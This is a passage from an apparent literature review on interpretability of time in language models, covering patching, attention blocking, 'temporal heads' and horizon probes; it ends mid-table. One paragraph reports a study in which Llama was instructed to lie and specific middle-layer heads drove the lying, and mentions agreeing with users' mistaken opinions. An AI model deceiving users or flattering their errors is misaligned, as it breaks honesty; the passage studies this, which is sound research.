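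The lack of effect in the early layers is no more informative, because later heads can still read the prohibition from its original position. The layer where recovery rises most is a more useful guide. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models compare numbers, uses this rule to place one step at layer 20, where average recovery jumps from 0.09 to 0.55. By the same rule, Rana's result points to layer 26.

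Patching can work best in early layers even when the internal signal of failure can be read clearly only in late ones. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports this pattern for errors caused by altering a prompt. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching in the first third of the layers fixed 73% of the errors, compared with 42% in the last third. A random patch also fixed 20.5%, so part of the early effect may come from any disturbance to the model.

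### Where models stop needing earlier tokens

Some tasks seem to have stages. One well-supported stage comes very early, when a model joins the pieces of a word that its vocabulary splits. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that this begins in layer 1, where a few heads send a weak signal from the previous piece to the last one and the MLP combines the two. Across twelve models, most of the joining happens in the first 6–30% of layers. Patching identified the depth, and a single direction read at that depth predicted well whether the joining would succeed. If a vocabulary split "decade" in two, a model would need to join the pieces before it could recognise the time phrase.

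To find the layer after which a model no longer needs its examples, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, gave models five translated examples and a new sentence, then blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. Blocking from an early layer left the models unable to translate. As the starting layer moved up through the middle of the model, translation scores rose steeply and then levelled off. In Llama-7B, they levelled off at about layer 14 of 32 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French. By then, the positions of the new sentence held enough information about the task for the model to translate without attending to the examples.

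To test another explanation, that attention of any kind stops mattering at this depth, Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the whole input, including the new sentence. Performance then recovered only when the blocking started much later, and in two of the model families it never fully recovered.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of 194 countries. Replacing the vectors of all earlier tokens with noise in the lower layers ruined the answers, but doing so in roughly the top 30% of layers made almost no difference. They also replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" partway through a run. This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when done below the top third of the layers, but within the top third the answer stayed "Rome".

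Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it. Their arithmetic results fit this proposal less well. When the model added single digits, noise was harmless only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced its accuracy to chance.

Copying a name fits it even less well. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts that name a person and then ask for the name. They let the final position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 neighbouring layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the 36 layers. Most of the reading happened in two groups of layers, one around layer 20 and one near the end, and blocking either group caused many errors. He and colleagues blocked the reading by setting attention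 weights to zero after the softmax, which, unlike ordinary knockout, does not raise the weights on other tokens.

The early layers still contributed to the copying. In two of the five prompt formats, the model often gave a wrong name or none when the other words in the prompt could not attend to the name. Letting them attend to it in only layers 5 and 6 restored many of the right answers. Testing only the final position would not have revealed this.

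The table compares these results by fractional depth, a layer's place on a scale from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

| Finding | Model | Fractional depth |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the pieces of a word | Twelve models | 0.06–0.30 |
| Translation no longer needs the examples | Llama-7B | 0.44–0.56 |
| Translation no longer needs the examples | BLOOM-3B | 0.50–0.67 |
| Translation no longer needs the examples | GPT-Neo 2.7B | about 0.78 |
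| Naming capitals tolerates noise in earlier tokens | Three models | 0.63–0.78 |
| Arithmetic tolerates noise in earlier tokens | Llemma-7B | about 0.9 |
| The final position reads a name to copy it | Qwen3-8B | about 0.56, and near 1 |

Even for the same task and test, the depth varies a great deal between models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that patching worked best at layers 12–18 in a base Llama model and at layers 24–32 in the instruction-tuned version. In Mohammadpour and Franke's small models, all trained on the same task, the important layer was sometimes the first and sometimes the second. A depth found in one model is only a rough guide to where to look in another.

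Early and later layers may also handle different parts of a task. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that models identify the valid response options in early layers and recall facts and reason in later ones. In horizon classification, the scores of "short" and "long" might thus rise together before the model favours either, so the probability of the right label would rise at an earlier layer than the logit difference.

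### Tense in eight languages

The best evidence of a middle stage for a property related to time comes from grammatical tense. *TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2025) studied tense in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. From the early layers on, probes at the main verb could distinguish past, present and future, and they did best in the later layers.

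To find where the model uses this information, they gave it a sentence such as "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence cut off before "ate". They added noise to the vectors of the words that mark tense, then restored the original activations in three neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring attention outputs recovered the most probability around layer 16, across languages and tenses. Restoring MLP activations had a weaker effect, near layer 15.

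The probes alone would suggest that tense is in every layer, but the restoration effect peaks halfway through the model. Neither the general importance of early layers nor the lack of later processing explains a peak there. But the peak may not be specific to tense. The missing verb appears in the first sentence, so the model can answer by copying it, and noise on that verb disrupts copying too. Layer 16 could therefore be where the model copies the verb. Testing prompts in which the verb has not appeared before would help distinguish between the two explanations.

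The exact depth is also uncertain. Zhang and Nanda found that noise can exaggerate a peak. Restoring three layers at once also blurs it. The study tested only one model, with five prompts per tense in each language.

Restoring activations tests whether the middle layers are sufficient, although Tumurchuluun and colleagues call them functionally necessary. A later experiment in their study comes closer to testing necessity. The researchers identified internal features linked to each tense and changed the strength of those features while the model chose among three forms of a missing verb. Amplifying the future-tense features fivefold at layer 15 raised accuracy on future sentences from 0.76 to 0.87, while removing them lowered it only to 0.75. The model can evidently use these features, but it seems to represent tense in other ways too.

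### A few heads in the middle layers

Two studies from 2026 trace an effect to a handful of heads in the middle layers. In one, *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be honest or to lie about factual statements. They then replaced the output of one head at a time in the honest run with its average from the lying runs. Most heads had little or no effect, and those with the most effect were in layers 13 to 15. Replacing the outputs of a handful of the top heads together produced most of the change in the answer, while doing the same with an equal number of random heads had almost no effect.

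Yang and colleagues also tracked the direction that separates true statements from false ones. The direction is about the same under both instructions in the early layers, begins to diverge around layer 9, and is nearly opposite in the late layers. This is consistent with the model first representing whether a statement is true and then converting that into the answer the instruction calls for.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the patching doesn't establish that this rotation causes the lies, because the same heads may produce both. The rotation is also less general than it first appears, since it was no larger than shuffled labels would give (p = 0.632) when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

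*In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies classification with solved examples, the format of the horizon prompt. Misleading labels in the examples can override the meaning of the item Pythia-1B has to classify. Patching in attention outputs from a prompt with correct labels closed 48% of the gap at layer 7, 42% at layer 11 and 26% at layer 10, but less than 11% at each of the other 13 layers. Patching four heads together closed 88%. The study found these heads sufficient but not necessary, so other heads can also produce the effect.

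### Tests that separate a stage from an artefact

Researchers should be able to detect a stage by blocking one specific route over different ranges of layers. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) used this approach after finding that a single position received 20–60% of the attention in certain middle layers of a model. The paper blocked attention to that position in one layer at a time, in all layers up to a chosen one, and in all layers from a chosen one onwards.

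For horizon classification in a 32-layer model, one could block the quotation mark's attention to the time phrase. If the model reads the phrase only in layers 12 to 16, the results should differ from those of a model that can read it in any layer.

| Layers with attention blocked | Reading happens only in layers 12–16 | Any group of layers can do the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Little loss | Little loss |
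| 12–16 | Large loss | Little loss |
| 17–31 | Little loss | Little loss |
| 0–31 | Large loss | Large loss |

The number of layers blocked also matters, so *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, repeats its tests with windows of three, five and seven layers. In *Deneb-Vritra*, blocking the route to the names in layer 16 lowered the shortcut rate by 41.2 points, but no single layer matched the effect of a four-layer window, so several layers apparently read the names.

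Finding no important layer is not yet evidence that a task is spread throughout the model. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched single layers and found no location for the effect it studied. It lists further tests needed to rule out a location that single-layer patches miss, including patching several layers together.

For early layers, the most useful check is whether a component handles the information that decides the answer. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained four-layer models to use a two-character selector to choose among several possible answers. Partway through training, removing one head in layer 0 raised the loss by 1.72 nats, against 1.07 for the next most important head. Sahasrabudhe concludes that this head routes the selector, but general damage to the model could also raise the loss. To test this, one could remove the head and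 then shuffle the selectors between examples. If the selector affects the output only through that head, shuffling should not raise the loss further. For horizon classification, one could remove an early head and then swap "next year" for "this week". If the logit difference still changes by the usual amount, the head matters for some reason other than carrying the time phrase.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* notes that restoring a single head's clean output has almost no effect if the rest of the residual stream is still corrupted. It therefore restores the previous layer's residual stream along with each head. It also reports how much restoring that stream achieves without the head, because only the recovery beyond this baseline can be attributed to the head.

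## Heads reported to handle dates and the order of events

Several studies go beyond layers and name individual heads that handle time. The label "temporal head" can refer to quite different things, such as a head that helps a model recall who was president in 2004 or one that only spreads its attention over many frames of a video. How much we can infer from the label depends on how the researchers chose the heads and what happened when they intervened on them.

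### Counting on from Monday

In an early forum post, *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They replaced each head's output in turn with three alternatives: zeros, its average output on nonsense such as "If dog is tree, her is", and its average output on sentences that kept "today" and "tomorrow" but not the day. With either average, replacing the output of head 10.3 (head 3 in layer 10, counting from 0) did the most damage. With zeros, two other heads looked just as important.

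The logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits directly to an intermediate vector, was used to see what each head writes. Head 10.3 mostly copies the day in the prompt. Only head 9.1 ranked the correct next day above the other six days in all seven prompts.

An attention map alone would understate the importance of head 9.1. At the last position, the head gives the day an average weight of only 0.21 and attends mostly to the marker that opens the text. When Gould and colleagues forced all the weight onto the day, the model's answers improved. They also found that this attention depends partly on the residual stream, which by layer 8 points towards the word "tomorrow". Subtracting five times that word's output vector lowered the weight on the day to 0.03, and adding the same amount raised it to 0.59.

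A circuit of these two heads and two MLPs, with the attention forced onto the right word, also gave the next month for 11 of 12 months. A still simpler version gave the next number for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100, although the intact model did badly on those prompts. So head 9.1 can move one step along several familiar sequences, including the days of the week. Gould and colleagues tested the head on something unrelated to time, and so avoided mislabeling it a temporal head. However, the simplified circuits show what the head can do, and the intact model's poor results with numbers suggest that the model doesn't always use this ability.

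### Facts that change by year

The best-documented claim is about facts that are true only for a time, such as who led South Korea in 2004. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched for the relevant heads with integrated gradients on edges, one of the better methods in the MIB comparison. They contrasted prompts about the same subject in different years, so that the year decided the answer. They built circuits for eight subjects in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for four kinds of undated fact, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit.

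A head counted as temporal if it appeared in almost every dated circuit and in none of the undated ones. This left heads 15.0 and 18.3 in Llama-2-7B, 17.15 in Qwen1.5-7B and 10.13 in Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). It is fairly easy for a head to be absent from the undated circuits, since these contain around 50 components on average and Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. Appearing in almost every dated circuit is harder, but all the dated prompts state a year, so a head that only responds to phrases like "In 1999" could qualify.

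The circuits also reproduce the models' behaviour less well than their scores suggest. If $B$ is the full model's logit difference and $P$ the circuit's, and $P$ lies between 0 and $B$, the score is

$$100 \cdot e^{-(B-P)/B}$$

A circuit that kept none of the logit difference would still score 37. The dated circuits averaged 55 in Llama-2, which corresponds to keeping roughly 40% of the difference, and 41 in Qwen, which corresponds to roughly 12%. The case for these heads therefore depends on the effects of intervening on them.

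Park and colleagues zeroed the heads and measured the probability of the right answer among the candidate answers for all the years. The table gives these probabilities as percentages, before and after zeroing. The last row is an F1 score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' teams | 41.9 → 40.0 | 32.4 → 32.0 | 24.4 → 24.8 |
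| National leaders | 80.7 → 75.6 | 57.2 → 49.4 | 72.1 → 69.6 |
| Chief executives | 27.5 → 21.3 | 19.6 → 16.6 | 30.8 → 30.7 |
| Defence budgets | 13.5 → 13.3 | 11.5 → 10.3 | 73.7 → 11.5 |
| Highest-grossing films | 23.1 → 9.4 | 16.7 → 10.8 | 21.4 → 21.6 |
| GDP | 10.4 → 10.7 | 9.6 → 9.5 | 12.2 → 11.7 |
| Inflation | 10.8 → 9.3 | 10.0 → 10.3 | 13.5 → 11.8 |
| All dated facts | 29.7 → 25.6 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 35.4 → 26.0 |
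| Undated facts | 61.8 → 61.7 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 59.8 → 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 55.4 → 54.9 | 49.7 → 49.5 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

In Llama-2 and Qwen, removing the heads lowers the scores on dated facts and barely changes the other scores. The losses are mostly on leaders, chief executives and films. Scores on GDP and inflation could hardly have fallen, because they were already close to chance, which is about 9% with one candidate for each year from 1999 to 2009.

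Phi-3 has the largest average loss, but nearly all of it comes from defence budgets. Without that category, the average loss is 0.7 points instead of 9.4. Phi-3's starting score of 73.7% on defence budgets is odd, since neither of the larger models scores above 13.5% on the same facts. Its circuits for defence budgets also contained only two or three components, even after Park and colleagues lowered the threshold for inclusion. The defence-budget result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The other six categories give little reason to call head 10.13 temporal.

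Park and colleagues compared the effect of removing these heads across tasks, but they didn't test the removal of random heads or other heads from the same layers, so we don't know how unusual a loss of 4.1 points in Llama-2 is. Dated facts might simply be easier to disrupt, because the model has to choose among several people who held the same office, while undated facts have no such close alternatives. A stricter control would put a year in front of a fact that the year doesn't affect, as in "In 2004, the capital of France was". Another would ask about the current holder of an office without naming a year.

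Llama-2 keeps 86% of its average probability on dated facts after these heads are removed, so the abstract overstates their role in calling them "primarily responsible" for processing temporal knowledge. Other heads may be making up for the loss. Park and colleagues list several "backup temporal heads" that appear in 70–80% of the dated circuits, including head 20.17, but did not remove them. Removing them together with the main heads would show how much of the recall depends on the whole group.

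### Editing the year

The editing test is stronger evidence. Park and colleagues averaged a head's value over prompts where the model gave the right answer for a year, then added that average at the year phrase of a prompt where the model got the same year wrong. In one example, this changed Llama-2's answer about who was Russia's president in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev.

Park and colleagues tried this edit with every head in the model and counted the successes. In Llama-2, head 18.3 had the most, and head 20.17 was also near the top. In Qwen, head 17.15 had the most. Wang and Veitch's results are a reason not to infer a location from a successful edit, but here the same edit was tried on every head, and the heads already identified in the circuits ranked at or near the top. In Phi-3 the edit had very little effect. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model's small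 size, but a simpler explanation is that head 10.13 is not the right head.

The test still doesn't show whether the added vector encodes a particular year or just strengthens whatever the prompt already states. Adding the vector for 1999 to a question about who was president in 2009 would distinguish these explanations. If the vector encodes the year, the model should output the name of the president in 1999.

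For Llama-2 and Qwen, "temporal head" can reasonably mean a head that, for some kinds of fact, helps select the answer that fits a stated year. There is some evidence that these heads also respond to years described without digits. When Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", the same heads still appeared in the circuits, though not always above the usual threshold. The heads were absent from the circuits for Roman numerals and for the number of sides of a shape, so they don't respond to just any number.

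### Dates and distances from now

A question can also specify a year by its distance from the present. *How Far Is Too Far?*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, compares questions that use "as of" and a year with questions that use a number of years ago. Its 1,140 questions cover five kinds of fact about well-known and less well-known subjects.

In the two Gemma models, absolute and relative dates are associated with different heads. These are heads 15.1 and 13.6, respectively, in Gemma-2-2B, and 21.1 and 22.5 in Gemma-3-4B. The split is partial in Llama-3.2-1B, with some overlap between its two heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, head 22.20 dominates for both phrasings.

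The thesis calls the heads "associated" with each kind of question, which places the claim on the lowest of Huang's five levels. The two phrasings also differ in wording and word order. A head that attends to a four-digit number and another that attends to "ago" would produce the same split, even if the model found the right fact entirely through other components. Removing each head and testing both kinds of question would be a fairly direct check. If the heads contribute to the answers as the split suggests, removing head 15.1 from Gemma-2 should harm questions with absolute dates more, and removing head 13.6 should harm relative ones more.

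*How Far Is Too Far?* describes the processing as distributed and does not assign it to a single component. Its behavioural results are consistent with this. Accuracy declined gradually as the questions reached further from the reference year, and in three of the four models it depended more on how prominent the subject was than on how the question stated the time. Many wrong answers seemed to come from competition between candidate answers that the model had represented. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that removing the heads they identified often makes Llama-2 answer with a president from another year.

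### Before and after

Putting events in order is a different task from handling dates, because the answer depends on how two events relate and may not involve a date. In *Temporal Token Matters*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a model that correctly answers "Is event A before B?" may contradict itself when "after" replaces "before". They used path patching to find a small set of heads that affect the answer, and only then examined where those heads attend. Some attend to time words and others to delimiters, the marks that separate parts of the text. They then removed the heads and adjusted their attention during a run, which improved the model's performance.

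Finding heads that affect the answer before interpreting their attention patterns avoids the main weakness of attention maps. It also makes the delimiter heads more interesting than their maps alone would suggest, since a head that changes the answer is probably not just using the delimiters as attention sinks.

The improvement is good evidence that the attention of these heads affects the answer. Yang and colleagues go further and take it as strong evidence that they have captured the model's internal logic of temporal ordering, but it is less clear whether the heads compute an order. Changing "before" to "after" reverses the right answer without changing the events, so a head could matter because it reads that word. The delimiter heads might be used in any comparison between two items. Questions such as "Is A above B?" would test both possibilities, much as the number prompts did for head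 9.1. Until such tests are done, "heads used in answering ordering questions" is a safer description than "temporal heads".

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares models' memory for the order of events in a long text with that of people who had read a full-length novel. It finds that the distance between events affects both in the same characteristic way. To locate information about order, it searches each head's activations for a single direction along which the events line up in their original sequence. During retrieval, one head stands out in each model: 8.11 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 14.21 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

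Choosing heads this way shows that order can be decoded from them. In a novel, though, a passage's place in the sequence is nearly the same as its position in the input, which transformers must track for every kind of task. The study therefore also scores heads on whether the same direction decodes order both when the model first reads the events and when it retrieves them. This test is stricter than an ordinary probe, but a direction that encodes position could also pass it.

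Memory for order can also depend on heads with a more general function. In Bajaj and colleagues' tests, removing induction heads, which help with any repeated text, made models worse at repeating a list of letters in order.

### Heads that attend to many frames

Video models offer another way to choose temporal heads, by how widely their attention spreads over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCUITPROBE*, require a head to give at least 10% of its attention to the video and to meet two conditions on how it divides that attention among $T$ frames. If $p_t$ is the share that goes to frame $t$, these use

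$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_t p_t\,(\tau_t - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the frame's position in the video, from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is the attention-weighted average position. The first measure is the effective number of frames, and the second is how far apart they are. The table shows both for a 16-frame video.

| Where the attention to the video goes | Effective frames | Spread |
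|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1 | 0 |
| Two neighbouring frames, equally | 2 | 0.03 |
| The first and last frames, equally | 2 | 0.50 |
| All 16 frames, equally | 16 | 0.31 |

The spread cannot exceed 0.5, so the threshold of 0.8 that Zhang and colleagues report may be a percentile and not a raw value.

A head that attends evenly to everything does well on both measures, whether or not it compares anything. Neither measure depends on the direction of time, because reversing the order of the attention shares leaves both unchanged. But direction does affect the models' answers. On questions they had answered correctly, playing the frames backwards lowered accuracy to 79.4% in Qwen2.5-VL and to about 54% in two versions of LLaVA-OneVision. The measures identify heads that could combine evidence from different moments, which is a much weaker property than tracking what happened first.

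Zhang and colleagues amplified these heads in one block of layers at a time, multiplying their outputs by a constant, and tested the models on TempCompass, a benchmark for understanding time in videos. The table gives the largest gain in accuracy among the six blocks, in percentage points.

| Model | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on video | +1.0 | +0.4 |
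| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on images | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Each of these results is the best of six attempts, so some gain would be likely by chance. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be in a test of 500 questions. On a test of that size, the largest gain would be 12 more right answers. In the image-trained model, amplifying heads in the later layers lowered accuracy by up to 1 point, although those are the layers where Zhang and colleagues expect the benefit.

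The comparison with control heads is more convincing than the size of the gains. With 16 frames, amplifying the selected heads raised the score from 73.6% to 75.2%, while amplifying random heads gave 73.2%. Heads that met only two of the three conditions gave at most 73.7%. With 32 frames, the selected heads again did best, at 75.5% against 74.2% for random heads. The study reports a single figure for random heads and does not show how much it varies between draws, but the comparison suggests that combining the conditions helps identify useful heads. In Qwen2.5-VL, these heads have broad attention, and amplifying them helps a little on questions about time. Amplifying the same heads might help just as much with counting objects that appear throughout a video.

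### Agreement across models, phrasings and tasks

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head numbers can't be expected to match between separately trained models, though a head's depth is easier to compare.

| Task | Model | Heads | Fractional depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for a stated year | Llama-2-7B | 15.0, 18.3 | 0.47, 0.56 |
| Facts for a stated year | Qwen1.5-7B | 17.15 | 0.53 |
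| Facts for a stated year | Phi-3-mini | 10.13 | 0.31 |
| Facts for a stated year | Llama-3-8B | 18.15, 23.26 | 0.56, 0.72 |
| Absolute and relative dates | Gemma-2-2B | 15.1, 13.6 | 0.58, 0.50 |
| Absolute and relative dates | Gemma-3-4B | 21.1, 22.5 | 0.62, 0.65 |
| Absolute and relative dates | Llama-3.2-1B | 11.26, 8.2 | 0.69, 0.50 |
| Absolute and relative dates | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.20 for both | 0.79 |
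| The next day | GPT-2 small | 9.1, 10.3 | 0.75, 0.83 |

Apart from Phi-3's doubtful head, the heads for dated facts and questions lie at relative depths between about 0.5 and 0.8. These depths agree somewhat, but the pattern isn't specific to time. Geva and colleagues found that models also read information about the subject of a factual statement in the middle to upper layers when no dates are involved. The entry for Llama-3-8B is less certain than the others because Park and colleagues' software did not fully support that model and produced less detailed circuits.

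Whether the same heads handle different phrasings of a date depends on the model. Llama-2 seems to use the same heads for a year and for an event that identifies the year. Qwen2.5 uses one head for absolute and relative dates, while the Gemma models use different heads for the two. These comparisons are based on circuits and associations. Removing a head identified with one phrasing and measuring the loss under another would be more convincing.

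Agreement across tasks is the least established kind, and it is the most important for justifying a name as general as "temporal head". One test would be to remove heads 15.0 and 18.3 from Llama-2 and ask the model whether one event came before another. Another would be to remove the heads that matter for event order and ask who was president in 2004. Horizon classification would be a further test, since "in five years" states a distance in time but doesn't require the model to recall a dated fact.

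## Short or long horizon: heads that encode the answer and heads that produce it

Few of the studies on dates and the order of events compared the heads that contain information about time with the heads that affect the answer. Gupta and Shenk did so for horizon classification. They trained a probe on every head of their seven models, patched every head between long-term and short-term sentences, and ranked the heads by each method. The rankings hardly agree, and Gupta and Shenk conclude that the heads that encode the horizon are not the heads that use it. The strength of this conclusion depends on what a probe can detect and how reliable the two rankings are.

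### Training a probe on a layer or a head

To train a probe on one layer, a researcher runs the model on thousands of labelled sentences and saves the residual stream vector $x$ at the last position of each. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that best predict the label:

$$P(\text{long}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

For example, if $x$ were (1.5, 0.5), $w$ were (2, −1) and $b$ were −1, then $w \cdot x + b$ would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe would give "long" a probability of 0.82. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on some of the sentences and reports the accuracy on the rest. A probe for a head uses the head's output as $x$. Each head needs its own probe, so covering every head of Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 probes.

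A probe can detect a signal that is too weak to affect the answer. Suppose a head gives "years" an attention weight of 0.01, and "years" would add 2 to the logit difference at full weight. The head then adds only 0.02. But training the probe can make $w$ as large as necessary, so the probe may still detect the horizon if nothing else in the head output obscures it. The model's later layers cannot adjust in this way because their weights are fixed. Many heads could therefore encode the horizon well and contribute almost nothing to the answer.

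### What the controls rule out

Gupta and Shenk ran three controls at every layer. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 49–51% accuracy, and replacing the learned direction with a random one gave 48–53%. Probes restricted to a low-dimensional part of the residual stream still reached 86–93%, which suggests that a few dimensions hold much of the signal.

The shuffled-label control is weaker than it looks, because no probe can predict shuffled labels on new sentences, and the score will be near 50% however flexible the probe is. On its own training sentences, a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers would score well above 50%, so these scores must come from held-out sentences. A stricter version, similar to the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, would give each of the 13 time phrases a random label and keep it throughout. "Today" and "in a decade" might both be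 labelled A, and "this week" and "next year" B. A probe that only recognises phrases would do well on this arbitrary task, so a horizon probe would have to do better to show that it detects more than the phrase.

There is some evidence that the probes do read more. Gupta and Shenk wrote a second set of sentences, about events that people are waiting for, with ten time phrases from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". Six of the ten are not among the 13 phrases in the original sentences. The average position along the probe's direction still rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of days (average $R^2$ between 0.905 and 0.954, depending on the model). Gupta and Shenk infer that models represent time on a logarithmic scale. However, the ten phrases are so evenly spaced on that scale that the logarithm has a correlation of 0.995 with their rank from 1 to 10. The result is therefore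 good evidence of an ordering, but little evidence about the exact scale.

Another useful control is a model with random weights. *When and How Long?* trained probes to read the day of the year from Pythia 1.4B at several stages of training. The $R^2$ was already 0.956 before training and ended at 0.998. Even a random network preserves some information about its input words, and a probe can find it. Gupta and Shenk's three controls do not include an untrained model, so part of their 99% accuracy may come from the words alone, especially in sentences that state the horizon. Their test data may also overlap with the training data, because they dropped pairs with a repeated short-term sentence, but a long-term sentence could still occur more than once.

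### Stated horizons are readable earlier

In all seven models, probes did best at an earlier layer when the sentence stated the horizon than when the sentence only implied it. The table gives the fractional depth of the best layer.

| Model | Horizon stated | Horizon implied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.53 |
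| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.14 | 0.33 |

This order makes sense because a probe can detect "in five years" as soon as a head has copied it to the last position, whereas the model has to infer that an estate plan is long-term.

The exact depths are less certain. The best accuracy is about 99% everywhere, so the best layer may be only slightly more accurate than its neighbours, and in Llama the two peaks are only one layer apart. Another measure divides the distance between the two groups of sentences by the spread within each group. It peaks in the first third of every model for both kinds of sentence, although the peak is about twice as high when sentences state the horizon.

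Gupta and Shenk also fitted an S-shaped curve to the gap between the two groups to look for the point where they separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the fitted midpoint was layer 737. It fell outside the model because the gap was still growing at the output. Part of this growth is unrelated to time, because Llama's residual stream vectors grow 136-fold in length from the first layer to the last. Gupta and Shenk conclude that the separation develops gradually and that no single layer produces it.

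### Patching along one direction

To test whether later layers use the horizon signal, Gupta and Shenk subtracted the average vector for short-term sentences from the average for long-term ones and scaled the result to length 1. They then changed the residual stream of a short-term run only along this direction, $\hat d$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{short}} + \left(h_{\text{long}} \cdot \hat d - h_{\text{short}} \cdot \hat d\right)\hat d$$

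If the long-term vector has a component of 3 along $\hat d$ and the short-term vector has a component of −1, the patch adds $4\hat d$ to the short-term vector and leaves its other components unchanged. Comparing how much this patch changes the output with how much replacing the whole vector does shows how much of the difference between the sentences this single direction carries.

In Gemma2-2B and Pythia-12B, this share fell steadily with depth (rank correlations between −0.86 and −1.00). The direction therefore accounted for more of the effect in early layers, roughly where the two groups of sentences were easiest to separate. The other five models showed no common pattern, with correlations from −0.62 to 0.83.

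In Llama-3.1-8B, patching along the direction had essentially no effect in any layer, although replacing the whole vector had an ordinary effect. Patching along the direction changed the output by a KL divergence of about $10^{-8}$ or less, while the other models reached $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$. Gupta and Shenk cannot tell whether Llama uses a very different direction or the experiment had a scaling error, and they call for a new run. An error seems more likely, since in the last layers almost any shift of this size should change the output by more than $10^{-8}$. Until someone repeats the experiment, we can't conclude anything from it about how Llama uses the horizon.

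### Most MLPs but few heads

Gupta and Shenk then patched heads and MLPs one at a time, copying each output from the long-term run into the short-term run. They counted a component as part of the horizon circuit if patching it lowered a normalised score by at least 0.01. The table shows how many components met this threshold when sentences stated the horizon. The counts are calculated from the percentages they report.

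| Model | MLPs | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23 of 28 (82%) | 44 of 448 (9.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 of 36 (89%) | 76 of 1,152 (6.6%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 of 36 (86%) | 53 of 1,152 (4.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 29 of 40 (72%) | 46 of 1,600 (2.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 of 32 (78%) | 57 of 1,024 (5.6%) |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 of 26 (19%) | 35 of 208 (16.8%) |
| Pythia-12B | 36 of 36 (100%) | 386 of 1,440 (26.8%) |

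In the Qwen and Llama models, most MLPs pass the threshold but only 3–10% of heads do. Gupta and Shenk take this to mean that the MLPs carry most of the signal. In Gemma, however, MLPs pass barely more often than heads. In Pythia, every MLP and more than a quarter of the heads pass. This fits Pythia's poor performance on the task, since the model may not have a mechanism for the threshold to single out.

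The comparison between heads and MLPs is not quite fair, because each layer in Llama has one MLP but 32 heads. If each of those heads lowered the score by 0.009, none would pass the threshold, although together they could lower the score by 0.288. Patching all the heads of a layer at once would be a fairer comparison with patching its MLP.

Gupta and Shenk also report that larger Qwen models concentrate the task in a smaller share of their heads, down from 9.8% to 2.9%. The share falls mainly because the largest model has more heads in total. The number of heads involved in the task barely changes, from 44 in the smallest model to 46 in the largest.

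They caution that the circuit was selected by applying a threshold to single components rather than by searching for a set that works together, so its size depends on how many components lie just above 0.01. They also note that the first MLP has the largest effect in most models, probably because replacing its output changes most of the information the model has about the input, and that whether a component raises or lowers the score can differ between stated and implied horizons. However, most MLPs outside Gemma still passed when the threshold varied from 0.001 to 0.15.

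### Two rankings of the same heads

To compare encoding with use, Gupta and Shenk ranked every head on several measures. They measured encoding mainly by the accuracy of a probe on the head's output, and use by the effects of patching and removing the head. The table gives the rank correlations for stated horizons, then the number of heads in the top ten by both probe accuracy and patching effect. The last column gives the number that two unrelated top-ten lists would share on average.

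| Model | Probe and patching | Probe and removal | Patching and removal | Shared heads, stated | Shared heads, implied | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
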